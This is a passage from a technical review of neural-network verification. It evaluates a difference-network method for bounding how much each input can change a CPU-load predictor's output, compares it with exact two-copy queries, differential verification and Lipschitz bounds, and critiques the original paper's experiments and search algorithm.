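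An on/off input has only two possible values, so this division ends immediately. If one copy of the original network has the switch fixed at 1 and another has it fixed at 0, the largest absolute difference between their outputs is exactly the impact of the switch. Neither copy needs labels or split neurons. All 13 inputs in the CPU case are switches, so Backeman and colleagues could have used this exact formulation with 12 inputs and no more neurons than their difference network has. The bounds for the 13 functions would have been the same or lower.

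### The exact question with two copies

An input with a continuous range needs a slightly larger construction. Two copies of the original network share all inputs except xᵢ, which has the value c in one copy and c′ in the other. A complete verifier then has to settle whether

NN(x[i→c]) − NN(x[i→c′]) > T

for some x in the box and some allowed values c and c′ of xᵢ. One order of subtraction is enough, because c and c′ can trade places. "Unsat" means that the input is insignificant, and "sat" comes with two inputs that differ only in xᵢ and whose outputs differ by more than T. Anyone can confirm that answer by running the network twice.

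For an original network with n inputs and N hidden neurons, the two constructions compare as follows:

| | Difference network | Two copies of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | n − 1 | n + 1 |
| Hidden neurons | 2N to nearly 4N as published, 2N with shared copies | 2N |
| Worked network | 1 input, 12 hidden neurons (10 if shared) | 3 inputs, 10 hidden neurons |
| Meaning of "unsat" | insignificant | insignificant |
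| Meaning of "sat" | undecided | significant |
| Smallest provable threshold for x₂ | 5.60 | 0.70 |

The difference network has two fewer inputs, but that does little to help a verifier that splits ReLUs into cases when the number of ReLUs is the same or higher. The looser question may therefore not take less computation than the exact one. Backeman and colleagues do not report results for the exact question on any of their networks, so the comparison is untested on the examples where it would matter most.

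Deciding exactly whether an input's impact exceeds a threshold is, in the worst case, as hard as ordinary verification. Let g be any network whose output never exceeds some positive number M, and add a switch s as an extra input so that the new output is ReLU(g(x) − M·s). This output is ReLU(g(x)) when s = 0 and always zero when s = 1. The impact of s therefore exceeds a threshold T ≥ 0 exactly when g exceeds T somewhere, so a procedure for checking impacts can also check ordinary output bounds.

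Run times for a closely related problem suggest that the difficulty arises even in small networks. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) study global robustness, which is how far the output can move when every input may shift by up to a small δ, anywhere in the input domain. The impact of xᵢ is the same quantity when xᵢ may shift across its full range and the other inputs stay fixed. They ran two exact solvers on paired copies of networks that predict fuel consumption. The solver built into Marabou at the time took 2 seconds with 8 hidden neurons, 130 seconds with 12 and 8 hours with 16. The other solver used mixed-integer linear programming, in which a zero-or-one variable records whether each ReLU is active. It took 0.8 seconds with 16 neurons and 74 seconds with 32. Neither solver finished within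 24 hours with 64 neurons.

These times come from an older version of Marabou and from queries in which all inputs varied, so they may overstate how long a query that varies a single input would take today. They still show that the choice of solver can make a very large difference for a network as small as the one in the CPU case.

### Following the difference through the network

This is difficult partly because a general verifier treats the two copies as one large network and starts by bounding each neuron separately. In the worked network, each copy's output ranges from 0.64 to 100.76. Subtracting one range from the other bounds the effect of x₂ at about 100, because the subtraction doesn't account for both copies having the same x₁.

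Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) demonstrated the problem in *ReluDiff* by joining two identical networks to the same input and using existing tools to try to prove that the outputs are equal, which should be trivial. DeepPoly could not prove it, and ReluVal, which combines symbolic intervals with domain splitting, timed out after several hours. ReluDiff took less than a second because it bounds the difference between corresponding neurons directly and carries that bound from layer to layer. This method, called differential verification, was originally developed to compare a network with a compressed version of itself on the same input.

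The rules become simpler when both copies have the same weights. In a weighted sum the bias cancels, so the new difference is the weighted sum of the old differences. ReLU leaves the difference unchanged if both neurons are certainly positive and makes it zero if both are certainly negative. Otherwise, the new difference lies between zero and its previous value.

Apply this to x₂, and let the first copy be the one with the larger x₂, which costs nothing because the copies can trade places. The input difference then lies in [0, 10]. For A the difference lies in [−0.7, 0], and for B in [0, 1.5]. The next layer gives [−1.44, 1.22] for C, [−0.92, 1.40] for D and [−1.72, 0] for E, and the output difference lies in [−2.79, 3.11]. The impact of x₂ is therefore at most 3.11, compared with 5.60 from the difference network. (The calculation uses a tighter ReLU rule that Paulsen and colleagues mention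 in a footnote and had not yet proved when they submitted the paper. It follows from the fact that ReLU never enlarges a difference.)

The improvement comes from comparing two runs that could happen. When x₂ rises, A can only fall and B can only rise, so their main effects on the output oppose each other. In the worst case, one of them changes the output while a ReLU blocks the other. The difference network allows both to change the output in the same direction. Without the assumption about which copy has the larger x₂, this simple form of difference tracking also loses its advantage and returns 5.91.

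To remove the rest of the looseness, we need to know which ReLUs are active. For x₁ ≥ 1.5, linear bounds show that A, B, C and D are positive and E is zero in both copies. If the analysis also keeps the two differences as −0.07d and 0.15d, where d is the difference in x₂, they combine to −0.0076d at the output, which gives an exact bound of 0.076 for this part of the box. Splitting the domain of the remaining inputs therefore helps an analysis that tracks the difference, but the difference network's gap in this region stays at 5.51 however finely x₁ is split.

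Wang and colleagues turn the same idea into linear constraints. Their interleaved encoding adds a variable for the distance between each pair of corresponding neurons. Suppose the distance Δy before ReLU lies in an interval, and let l be the smaller of 0 and its lower end, and u the larger of 0 and its upper end. The distance Δx after ReLU then satisfies

l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δx ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l)

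whenever l < u. These are the two straight lines that enclose every possible pair of distances. On a small network with two inputs and a shift of 0.1, the exact output difference lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. Linear constraints on the two copies separately give a range 10.9 times as wide, and the interleaved constraints give one 1.38 times as wide. On the fuel networks with 8 to 32 neurons, the bounds came out 13% to 40% above the exact values, and the largest of these took 5 seconds where the faster exact solver took 74. The method also handled an image classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons in about three and a half hours. No exact value exists for that network, but an attack that searched for large changes found about a third of the certified bound, so the bound is less than three times too high.

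Later work links several runs in other ways. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) considers one perturbation that an attacker adds to several different inputs, and refines the bounds of the runs together. Those runs share the perturbation, while the two runs that define an impact share every input except the one being assessed. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) is closer to what is needed here. It uses a range for each neuron in each run and a separate range for each difference between runs, which it calls a relational neuron, within a search that splits undecided problems into cases. Combining these ranges with case splitting reduced the bound to 0.076 on part of the worked example.

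### Keeping the differences linked

Plain intervals bound the size of each difference but do not record which differences have the same origin. Zonotopes do, because they describe each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range over [−1, 1]. A ReLU that could be either active or inactive adds a new variable for the approximation error. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) carries three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network and one for the difference between them. Its tool, VeryDiff, compares two networks on the same input.

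Bounding the impact of an on/off input is exactly this problem. Fixing the input at 1 in one copy of the network and at 0 in the other gives two networks on the remaining inputs, with identical weights and slightly different biases in the first hidden layer. VeryDiff's rule for weighted sums includes a term for the difference in biases, so the on/off input enters the calculation only through that term. When Teuber and colleagues tested whether two numerical outputs stay within a given distance, VeryDiff's median speed-up over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the ninth. They found no such benefit when checking whether two networks always choose the same class, since a bound on the difference often still allows two nearly equal outputs to swap order. An impact is a numerical distance, so bounding it is the first kind of question, for which VeryDiff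 was faster.

A continuous input has to take two different values, and VeryDiff's starting point, a difference of zero at every input, rules that out. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, extend the method to two runs of one network on different inputs. Some obvious starting points fail. If both runs use the same variable for an input, the analysis covers only pairs with equal values and is unsound. If they use unrelated variables, the analysis loses the information that the values are close. The solution splits the variation into a shared part and a private part for each run. For an input with midpoint m and half-width r, and runs that may differ by at most ε, the two values are

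m + (r − ε/2)e₁ + (ε/2)e₂ and m + (r − ε/2)e₁ + (ε/2)e₃,

with e₁, e₂ and e₃ ranging over [−1, 1]. A proof in the proof assistant Isabelle confirms that these expressions produce exactly the allowed pairs when ε lies strictly between zero and the full width 2r.

The bound ε can differ from input to input, and computing the impact of xᵢ requires the two extreme values that the lemma leaves out, ε = 0 and ε = 2r. Every input that stays fixed takes ε = 0, which reduces both expressions to m + re₁, so the two runs share the same value. For xᵢ, setting ε = 2r removes the shared part and lets the two values vary independently over the whole range. With these settings, the zonotope rules bound the impact of x₂ in the worked network at about 3.1 without any splitting.

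TwoSafe, a tool by Athavale and colleagues, proved robustness for a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in 1.4 seconds, and for a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs in about three minutes to almost two hours. The earlier solver-based tool they compare it with had been tested on at most 15 ReLUs. On these two networks, it ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples. All these proofs concern the predicted class under small input shifts of 0.001 or 0.01, with inputs scaled to a range about two units wide. With the larger shift, several TwoSafe queries on the 500-ReLU network ran out of time or memory. Bounding an impact means letting one input vary across its entire range while the others stay fixed, and nobody has measured whether this is easier or harder than proving robustness to small shifts.

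Athavale and colleagues also warn that if an analysis cuts an input's range in half and examines each half with both runs inside it, it misses the pairs with one value in each half. Inputs that the runs share can be split as usual. For the input under study, the analysis must either check every pairing of the parts, as it must when dividing the range for the difference network, or split the variables e₁, e₂ and e₃, as TwoSafe does.

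### Bounds on the slope

A simpler method is to bound how steeply the output can change with xᵢ. A Lipschitz bound for xᵢ is a number L such that changing xᵢ by d, with the other inputs fixed, changes the output by at most L·|d|. The impact of xᵢ is then at most L times the width of its range.

The crudest valid L is the sum, over all paths from xᵢ to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. For x₂ this gives 0.591, so the impact is at most 5.91. The difference network never gives a looser bound, because ReLU does not widen an interval, but here its bound of 5.60 is only slightly tighter.

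Keeping the signs gives a much better L with little extra computation. Paulsen and colleagues compute an interval for the slope by working backwards from the output. A ReLU that is always positive leaves the slope interval unchanged, one that is always zero sets it to zero, and an uncertain one extends it to include zero. Each weight then multiplies the interval, and a negative weight swaps its ends. On the full box, all five neurons of the example network count as uncertain under plain interval bounds, and the slope with respect to x₂ lies in [−0.279, 0.311]. Multiplying the larger absolute value, 0.311, by the range of ten gives 3.11, the same as difference tracking, because both calculations multiply the same weights and let each ReLU either pass or block an effect.

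Paulsen and colleagues use these slopes to choose which input to split next. For each input, they bound the slope of the difference between two networks and multiply that bound by the width of the input's range. For a single network, multiplying the width by the larger absolute slope bound gives a sound bound on the input's impact, and one backward pass is enough for all inputs. For a device with 13 functions, or 1,300, this could identify the clearly unimportant inputs before a verifier starts.

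A slope bound can also be the looser one. The network ReLU(x − 9) on [0, 10] stays at zero until x reaches 9 and then rises to 1, so the impact of x is 1. The network's slope lies in [0, 1], so the slope bound is 10. The difference network gives exactly 1, because increasing x never lowers the output and the construction has no opposing effects to cancel. Following the difference forwards also gives 1 if the analysis caps it by the neuron's own range, as Paulsen and colleagues do. All these bounds are sound, so an engineer can start with the ones that take the least computation, keep the smallest for each input, and ask the exact two-copy question only for inputs whose bound is still above T.

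## The published experiments

Backeman and colleagues tried the difference network in two small experiments, first on networks trained to compute known polynomials and then on the CPU-load network. In both, they wanted an upper bound on each input's impact. Marabou only checks whether the difference network's output can exceed a given value, so they used binary search to find the bound.

### From yes-or-no answers to a number

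The search starts with an interval from 0 to a guessed upper limit and asks Marabou whether the difference network can exceed the midpoint. If it can, the upper half of the interval remains, and otherwise the lower half. The search stops once the interval is at most 1 wide. For function 11 of the CPU network, a starting limit of 12.5 would lead to the reported value of 9.76 in four queries:

| Value tested | Can the difference network exceed it? | Remaining interval |
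|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | yes | 6.25 to 12.5 |
| 9.375 | yes | 9.375 to 12.5 |
| 10.9375 | no | 9.375 to 10.9375 |
| 10.15625 | no | 9.375 to 10.15625 |

These steps are a reconstruction, because the paper gives neither the starting limits nor the individual answers. The printed algorithm would not produce these steps. It has two errors that the program behind the results evidently did not have. It computes the midpoint only once, before the loop, so with any starting limit above 2 it repeats the same query forever. It also checks whether the difference exceeds the midpoint for every x, but the intended condition must be for some x.

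A third feature of the printed algorithm does seem to have affected the results. The algorithm returns the midpoint of the last interval, about 9.77 in the example, although the bound Marabou has proved is the upper end, about 10.16. Apart from rounding, all the reported values are odd multiples of 100/256 ≈ 0.39. Midpoints of intervals 0.78 wide have this form, and 0.78 is the first width below 1 reached by repeatedly halving 100, 50, 25 or 12.5. The proven bounds are therefore probably about 0.39 above the published ones. This is an inference from the numbers, and Backeman and colleagues do not discuss it.

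The query counts are consistent with the same interpretation. The 13 functions took 52 queries, or four each, which is the number needed when starting from a limit of 12.5. A polynomial with ten inputs took about 60 queries, or about six per input, which suggests a limit of 50.

In their talk, Backeman and colleagues list the need to guess a starting limit as a drawback. If the guess is too low, the search ends just below it and reports a false bound, so they recommend checking the limit first. This error does not affect the published values if the limits were 12.5 or higher, because the largest value, 11.33, belongs to an interval that ends at 11.72. Interval bound propagation would make the guess unnecessary, because one pass through the difference network gives a limit that is certainly high enough. The published intervals are coarse, but seven more queries per input would have narrowed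 each one to less than 0.01.

### Ten linear polynomials

The first experiment uses functions of the form

f(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₀x₁₀,

where each input is 0 or 1 and each coefficient is a whole number from 1 to 10. Switching xᵢ changes f by exactly cᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. If a network has learned f perfectly, the impact of each input equals its coefficient, so there is a correct answer to compare with. Backeman and colleagues drew ten such polynomials at random, trained a network on each and estimated the impact of all 100 inputs.

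Many estimates are good. For the second polynomial, coefficients of 5, 4 and 7 come out as 5.08, 4.30 and 7.42. In 46 of the 100 cases the coefficient lies inside the final interval of the search, so the answer is as accurate as the stopping rule allows. Another 25 estimates are too high by less than 1. The other 29 are too high by more than 1, and they are spread over seven of the ten polynomials:

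| Polynomial | Estimates more than 1 too high | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 estimated as 11.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 estimated as 2.73 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 estimated as 6.64 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 estimated as 7.42 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 estimated as 8.98 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 estimated as 3.52 |
| 7 | 0 | 9 estimated as 9.77 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 estimated as 8.20 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 estimated as 3.52 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 estimated as 6.64 |

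Backeman and colleagues single out the third polynomial and suggest that its network was poorly trained and had a high validation error (error on data not used for training). The third polynomial has the most misses, but 22 of the 29 occur on other polynomials, and the tenth has a miss just as large.

The method is least accurate on small coefficients, which are the ones it is meant to find. Every error greater than 2 is on a coefficient of 6 or less. Nine of the 100 coefficients equal 1. The method estimates two of these at 1.17 and the other seven at between 2.73 and 6.64, so an engineer using the estimates to choose which inputs to drop would have kept most of the least important ones.

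All the large errors are overestimates. No estimate is more than 0.36 too low, which is within the 0.39 that the midpoint can account for. A loose bound would produce this pattern, because it can only be too high. Poor training could also produce it, because in a badly fitted network the effect of an input depends on the values of the other inputs. The impact is the largest of these effects, so it tends to exceed the true coefficient.

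The published data cannot separate the two causes, training error and a loose bound, but reporting each network's largest prediction error could have helped. If a network is never wrong by more than ε, the impact of an input differs from its coefficient by at most 2ε, because a change in output is the difference between two predictions. In the tenth polynomial, a coefficient of 1 was estimated as 6.64. The difference network there exceeds 6.25, so if training error were the whole explanation, the network would have to be wrong by more than 2.6 somewhere. A smaller maximum error would prove that the bound was loose. The other estimates for this polynomial weakly suggest that it was, since eight of the ten are within 0.6 of their coefficients, which would be unexpected if the network fit poorly overall.

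Training error can also make an estimate too low, as the network trained on 100x₁ + x₂ shows. Backeman and colleagues print its weights. It has three hidden neurons, but for inputs between 0 and 1 two of them always output zero, and the network reduces to

NN(x₁, x₂) ≈ 99.55x₁ + 0.61x₂ + 0.54.

The difference networks are exact here and give impacts of 99.55 and 0.61, while the true coefficients are 100 and 1. With a threshold of 0.7, Marabou would correctly prove x₂ insignificant in the network, even though x₂ changes the original function by more than 0.7. The network's predictions are still within about 0.55 of the function everywhere on the box.

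Linear polynomials are also an easy test. Ordinary linear regression would recover their coefficients from the training data, without a network or a verifier. The polynomials contain no interactions between inputs, which are the reason for searching over all settings of the other inputs.

### The CPU-load network

The second experiment applies the same search to the device with 13 functions. The last column below shows the reported values plus 0.39, assuming the reported values are midpoints.

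| Functions | Reported impact (percentage points) | Probable proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 1.95 | 2.34 |
| 7, 10, 12 | 2.73 | 3.13 |
| 8 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| 11 | 9.76 | 10.16 |

Backeman and colleagues conclude that functions 0, 1 and 3 never change the load by more than roughly one percentage point, provided that the network is accurate. If the proven bound is 1.56, "roughly one" is a loose approximation, and an engineer who ignores one of these functions and adds one point to the predicted load may add too little.

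The paper also concludes that function 11 has by far the greatest impact. The figures don't establish this because they are upper bounds, and some may be much looser than others. Function 11 could have a loose bound and a true impact of only 3 points, while function 8 has a true impact of 3.5. Confirming the ranking would require a configuration in which switching function 11 on or off changes the prediction by more than 3.91 points, the bound for function 8. Finding one takes only a few runs of the network if the effect is as large as the bound suggests. The paper reports no such check, and unlike the polynomials, this network has no known coefficients to compare with.

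### Training the network again

Training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data can differ in how much impact each input has and in how long they take to verify. Backeman and colleagues cite this as one reason repeated experiments are complicated, and they report no averages or spreads over several runs.

The slides of Backeman and colleagues' talk contain what appears to be a second run on the CPU data. In it, they tested three fixed thresholds instead of searching for a bound. With a threshold of 2, all but two functions counted as insignificant. With a threshold of 1, only four did, and with 0.5, none did.

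These results cannot come from the network in the paper. For that network, the difference networks of five functions (7, 8, 10, 11 and 12) exceed 2.34, so at least five functions would fail at a threshold of 2. At a threshold of 1, no more than three could pass. The verdict therefore changed for at least three functions between the two runs at the threshold of 2. Both sets of verdicts may be correct, since each describes its own network, but the engineers would have to repeat the analysis whenever they retrain. A verdict that depends on the random starting weights is also weak evidence about the device itself.

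Some networks also took a long time to verify, most often those with a high validation error. Backeman and colleagues say they would abort such a task and train again. That is reasonable in practice, but it means the published running times leave out the slow cases, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

### Comparison with enumeration

Enumerating every input setting would be enough for both the CPU network, whose 13 switches have 8,192 settings, and the polynomials, whose ten inputs have only 1,024. If the CPU network's ten hidden neurons form a single layer, one prediction takes 140 multiplications and all 8,192 take about 1.1 million, which a laptop completes in well under a second. For each function, a program then compares the predictions for the 4,096 pairs of configurations that differ only in that function. The largest difference is the function's exact impact on real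 configurations.

The halving search took about 26 seconds for the same 13 functions and returned upper bounds. Much of that time may be avoidable, because the prototype reloads the model from disk for every query. Single queries took between 1 and 500 milliseconds on the CPU network. On the polynomials they took about 1 millisecond, yet the total was still about 16 seconds. A better program would narrow the speed gap with the exact method, but its bounds could be no tighter than that method's answers.

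So neither experiment shows that the method makes an otherwise infeasible analysis feasible. The small size could still have been useful, because enumeration would have given the true impact of all 113 inputs in the two experiments. Comparing these values with the bounds would have shown how loose the method is in practice, and comparing them with the polynomial coefficients would have isolated the training error. (Part of the looseness could come from partly open switches, which the bounds also cover.)

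Both experiments also leave out the step the paper is named for, which is proving a property of an upper network. Every reported query concerns a difference network. Backeman and colleagues do not prove, for example, that the load stays below 90% in an upper network with 12 inputs, and they do not compare the time for such a proof with the time on the original network.

### Later work by the same group

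In May 2026, Jelačić, one of the five authors, returned to the method in *Machine Learning for Predictive Modeling and Abstraction in Industrial-Scale Systems*, a thesis for the Swedish licentiate, a degree that comes before the doctorate. Jelačić reprints the 2023 paper unchanged, including the faulty algorithm, and acknowledges that the method's practical scalability has not been demonstrated. The thesis also describes the method as limited to networks with one hidden layer, but the paper's worked example has two. The description may refer to the prototype.

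The group has since turned to other techniques for CPU load. Jelačić includes a 2025 paper, *A Conformal Prediction-Based Framework for CPU Load Forecasting*, about a dual-core device on which the researchers switched 27 tasks on and off. They measured 7,129 of the roughly 134 million possible configurations. They then used a technique called conformal prediction to place an interval around each predicted load, designed to contain the measured load with 90% probability. In tests, the intervals contained it in 88% to 90% of cases. Unlike a Marabou proof about the network, this guarantee concerns the measured load and so accounts for the network's errors. However, it allows the load to fall outside the interval for one configuration in ten, while a Marabou proof covers every configuration.

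The 2025 paper finds the demanding tasks with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs according to each input's average contribution over combinations of the others. Because this is an average, a task that adds a lot of load in a few configurations can still have a low Shapley value, so a low value does not justify leaving the task out of an overload check. A difference network could supply a worst-case bound, but the paper does not compute one. Enumeration would have been feasible even with 27 switches, since computing all the predictions of a network with ten hidden neurons takes about 38 billion multiplications, or a few minutes at most. The device runs hundreds of tasks, and a network with all of them as inputs would test input removal on a problem too large to enumerate.

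## What a result on the reduced network proves about the original

Results proved on a reduced network carry over to the original through the inequality NN⁻(x′) ≤ NN(x) ≤ NN⁺(x′), where x′ is x without the removed input xᵢ.

### Which results carry over

If NN⁺(x′) stays at or below a limit c throughout the reduced box, then NN(x) ≤ NN⁺(x′) ≤ c for every x in the original box. In the same way, a lower limit on the lower network's output also holds for the original network.

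The lower network can also prove that the original exceeds an upper limit c. If NN⁻(x′) > c at a single point x′, then NN(x) > c for every x that agrees with x′ on the remaining inputs. In the CPU case, this would be a predicted overload that no setting of the removed switch can prevent. Backeman and colleagues use the lower network only as half of the difference network, but it is enough on its own for this kind of proof.

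| Result on a reduced network | Conclusion about the original |
|---|---|
| NN⁺ ≤ c everywhere | NN ≤ c everywhere |
| NN⁻ ≥ c everywhere | NN ≥ c everywhere |
| NN⁻ > c at some x′ | NN > c at x′, for every value of xᵢ |
| NN⁺ < c at some x′ | NN < c at x′, for every value of xᵢ |
| NN⁺ > c at some x′ | none yet |
| NN⁻ < c at some x′ | none yet |

In the worked example, x₂ is removed and the limit is 50. The upper network stays below 50 for x₁ up to 4.65, so the original does too, whatever x₂ is. The lower network exceeds 50 from x₁ = 5.21 upwards, so the original does too. Between these two values, the reduced networks can't prove whether the original is above or below 50. The original crosses the limit at about x₁ = 4.93, and x₂ shifts the crossing by less than 0.01.

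### False alarms and refinement

Marabou proves that the original network's output never exceeds a limit of 101. The upper network exceeds that limit for x₁ above about 9.75 and reaches 103.48 at x₁ = 10, so a verifier returns a counterexample such as x₁ = 10. This counterexample can be tested on the original network by fixing x₁ at 10 and varying x₂. The output is then a chain of straight segments, which a program can follow from bend to bend to find the exact maximum. Here the maximum is 100.76, so the violation is a false alarm. If the removed input is a switch, running the original network once for each of its two settings is enough. If it is continuous, testing only the two ends of its range can miss a real violation, because the output may peak in between.

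This test rules out a violation only at x′, not at nearby points. The original could still break the limit at x₁ = 9.9, for example, so the proof needs a tighter bounding network. Elboher and colleagues handle the same difficulty with a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. They verify the small network and stop if the answer is "unsat". Otherwise they run the original on the counterexample. If the violation is real, they stop, and if not, they undo part of the abstraction and start again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a general description of the loop, in which the refinement step must continue until the old counterexample no longer violates the condition.

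Elboher and colleagues refine by separating hidden neurons they had merged. Backeman and colleagues propose no refinement for removed inputs, but two methods follow from the construction.

One way to eliminate false alarms is to restore the removed inputs to the upper network one at a time. In the notation of the earlier proof, restoring an input lowers its increasing copy from the maximum to the input's actual value and raises its decreasing copy from the minimum to the same value. Neither change can raise the output, so the new network's output lies between those of the original and the old upper network. If n inputs were removed, the network computes the original function again after at most n rounds, and false alarms are then impossible.

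The counterexample can help choose which input to restore. For merged neurons, Elboher and colleagues multiply how much merging changed a neuron's value at the counterexample by how much it changed an incoming weight. In their example, three neurons with the values 1, 4 and 2 share a merged neuron with the value 4. The largest products for each neuron are 9, 0 and 4, so they separate the first neuron. For removed inputs, one can restore each input in turn at the point x′, take the largest output over that input's range, and choose the input that lowers the output most. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to verifiers that split ReLUs into cases. It uses the false counterexample to find where the bounds are too loose, and reports smaller search trees and shorter verification times than established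 methods.

The other method is to divide the range of the removed input, as for the difference network, and verify an upper network for each part. Every x belongs to some part, so if all these networks stay within the limit, the original does too. In the worked network, dividing the range of x₂ in half lowers the highest bound from 103.48 to 102.12, and dividing it into three equal parts lowers it to 101.67. Proving the limit of 101 takes 12 parts. The original's maximum is only 0.24 below that limit, and the closer the limit is to the maximum, the finer the division has to be. If the limit equals the maximum and the removed input is continuous, there may be no finite division that is fine enough.

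Elboher and colleagues found that starting from the coarsest network almost always took less time than starting from a more careful abstraction, even though it can require more rounds. This suggests removing every candidate input first and restoring only those that cause false alarms. However, they tested merging neurons, which makes a network smaller, whereas removing inputs may enlarge its hidden layers.

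### Freezing the input and adding a slack

An engineer who leaves a function out of the overload check and adds one percentage point to the result is not using the upper network. That engineer freezes the input at some constant a, for instance "off", and adds a slack T. If the impact of xᵢ is at most T, then NN(x) and NN(x[i→a]) differ by at most T, because the two points differ only in xᵢ. Hence

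NN(x[i→a]) − T ≤ NN(x) ≤ NN(x[i→a]) + T.

To prove that the original stays below 90%, it is enough to prove that the frozen network stays below 90 − T.

Freezing requires no labels or split neurons, so the frozen network has one fewer input and the same hidden neurons as the original. It also provides both bounds at once. Engineers first have to prove the slack, which involves the original network, but they can reuse that proof for every later question about the same network.

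Which model gives the better bound depends on where T comes from. Let D be the maximum of the difference network. For every x′,

NN⁺(x′) = NN⁻(x′) + NNdiff(x′) ≤ NN(x[i→a]) + D,

because the lower network never exceeds the original. The upper network is therefore never looser than freezing the input and adding D, whatever the constant a. Anyone who has already built the difference network should use its upper half directly, unless the extra hidden neurons make it too slow to verify.

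With the exact impact as the slack, the order can be reversed. Freezing x₂ at 0 in the worked network gives these upper bounds on the output:

| Reduced model | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Frozen at 0, plus the difference network's maximum (5.60) | 106.36 |
| Frozen at 0, plus the bound from difference tracking (3.11) | 103.87 |
| Upper network | 103.48 |
| Frozen at 0, plus the exact impact (0.70) | 101.46 |
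| Frozen at 0, plus the largest rise above the frozen output (0.12) | 100.88 |
| Original network | 100.76 |

The last slack in the table is smaller than the impact because only a rise in the output can break an upper limit, so the slack counts only how far NN(x) can rise above NN(x[i→a]). In the worked network, moving x₂ away from 0 raises the output by at most about 0.12, which is small enough to prove the limit of 101. The undivided upper network cannot prove that limit. Computing this slack exactly is also a slightly smaller problem than computing the impact exactly, since one of the two copies of the network has xᵢ fixed at a. A good choice of a can reduce the slack further. If increasing xᵢ can only raise the output, fixing it at its maximum makes the slack zero, because no other value of xᵢ gives a higher output.

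Other work on shrinking networks uses the same kind of rule, with an error bound in place of the impact. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, merges hidden neurons that have the same biases and the same total weights from each group in the preceding layer. The smaller network computes the same function, so a property holds for one network exactly when it holds for the other. Few networks have many such neurons, so Prabhakar also merges neurons that differ slightly and bounds the resulting difference in the outputs.

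*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) computes such an error bound ε for any pair of networks with the same inputs and outputs. Xiang and Shao joined each of 27 collision-avoidance networks, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, to a substitute with two layers of 10, and bounded the difference between the outputs. They then checked a safety property on the substitutes, with the unsafe region enlarged by ε. In 18 cases the substitute passed this check, which proves that the original is safe. The other nine cases were undecided.

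Xiang and Shao attribute the undecided cases mainly to error bounds that are too large. Their results support this for six of the nine. Every safe original with an ε of up to 0.0254 received a proof, and none with an ε of 0.0369 or more did. The other three originals are unsafe, so no reduction in the error bound could have produced a proof of safety. Proving them unsafe would have required the opposite rule, that if a substitute breaks the limit by more than ε, the original breaks it at the same input. The method decided 18 of the 27 networks but saved a smaller share of the time, because the nine undecided networks still need checking and account for about 80% of the 2,238 seconds that checking all the originals took.

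### Removing several inputs

Impacts add up. Let x and y be two points in the box that differ only in the inputs of a set S. Starting from x, change one of these inputs at a time to its value in y. Every intermediate point lies in the box, because each input may take any value in its range independently of the others. Each step changes the output by at most the impact of the input that moves, so

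|NN(x) − NN(y)| ≤ the sum of the impacts of the inputs in S.

All the inputs in S can therefore be frozen together, with this sum as the slack. For the CPU network, the three functions with the smallest effects probably each have a proven bound of 1.56 points, so an engineer who leaves out all three has to add about 4.7 points of slack. The bounds for all 13 functions add up to about 40 points, so the predicted loads of any two configurations differ by at most that much.

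The sum of the individual impacts can be higher than the joint effect. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) ranges from 0 to 1 on [0, 1]², so the joint effect of the two inputs is 1. Each input also has an impact of 1, reached when the other input is 1, so the impacts sum to 2. A single verifier query can find the exact joint effect by comparing two copies of the network in which the inputs in S may differ and the rest are equal.

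It might seem that a difference network with several inputs removed would always give a bound at least as good as the sum of the separate difference networks' maxima. It does not. Consider

NN(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 1.5)

with a = b = ReLU(x₁), c = d = ReLU(x₂) and both inputs in [0, 1]. The neurons cancel in pairs, so the output is always 0. If only x₁ is removed, the upper network sets a = 1 and b = 0, but c and d still cancel, and the output ReLU(1 − 1.5) is 0. The same happens for x₂. If both inputs are removed, nothing cancels, and the upper network returns ReLU(2 − 1.5) = 0.5. The separate bounds add up to 0, while the joint bound is 0.5. In the previous example the joint difference network gives 1 and the sum gives 2. Either bound can be the smaller one, so it is worth computing both.

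Even if no single input can change a network's decision, changing several together might. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ on [0, 1]², and suppose the sign of f decides between two classes. At (0, 0) the value is 1.5. Changing either input alone can lower it only to 0.5, but changing both can lower it to −0.5, which flips the sign. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) state the general point for explanations of single predictions. They note that two features can each be irrelevant alone but matter jointly, so a verifier's separate verdicts do not justify letting both vary. Impacts, unlike these yes-or-no verdicts, can be added. Each input here has an impact of 1, and the sum of 2 exceeds the starting value of 1.5, so the impacts do not rule out a flip.

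A verdict of "insignificant" has the same weakness. If ten inputs each pass the test with a threshold of one point, removing them all may shift the output by as much as ten points. An engineer can keep the total possible shift within a limit by removing the inputs with the smallest bounds first and stopping when the sum of the bounds reaches the limit. The engineer can also test the whole set at once. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) does this for single predictions by using the verifier to check whether all the features already released and all the new candidates can vary together.

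### Networks that choose between classes

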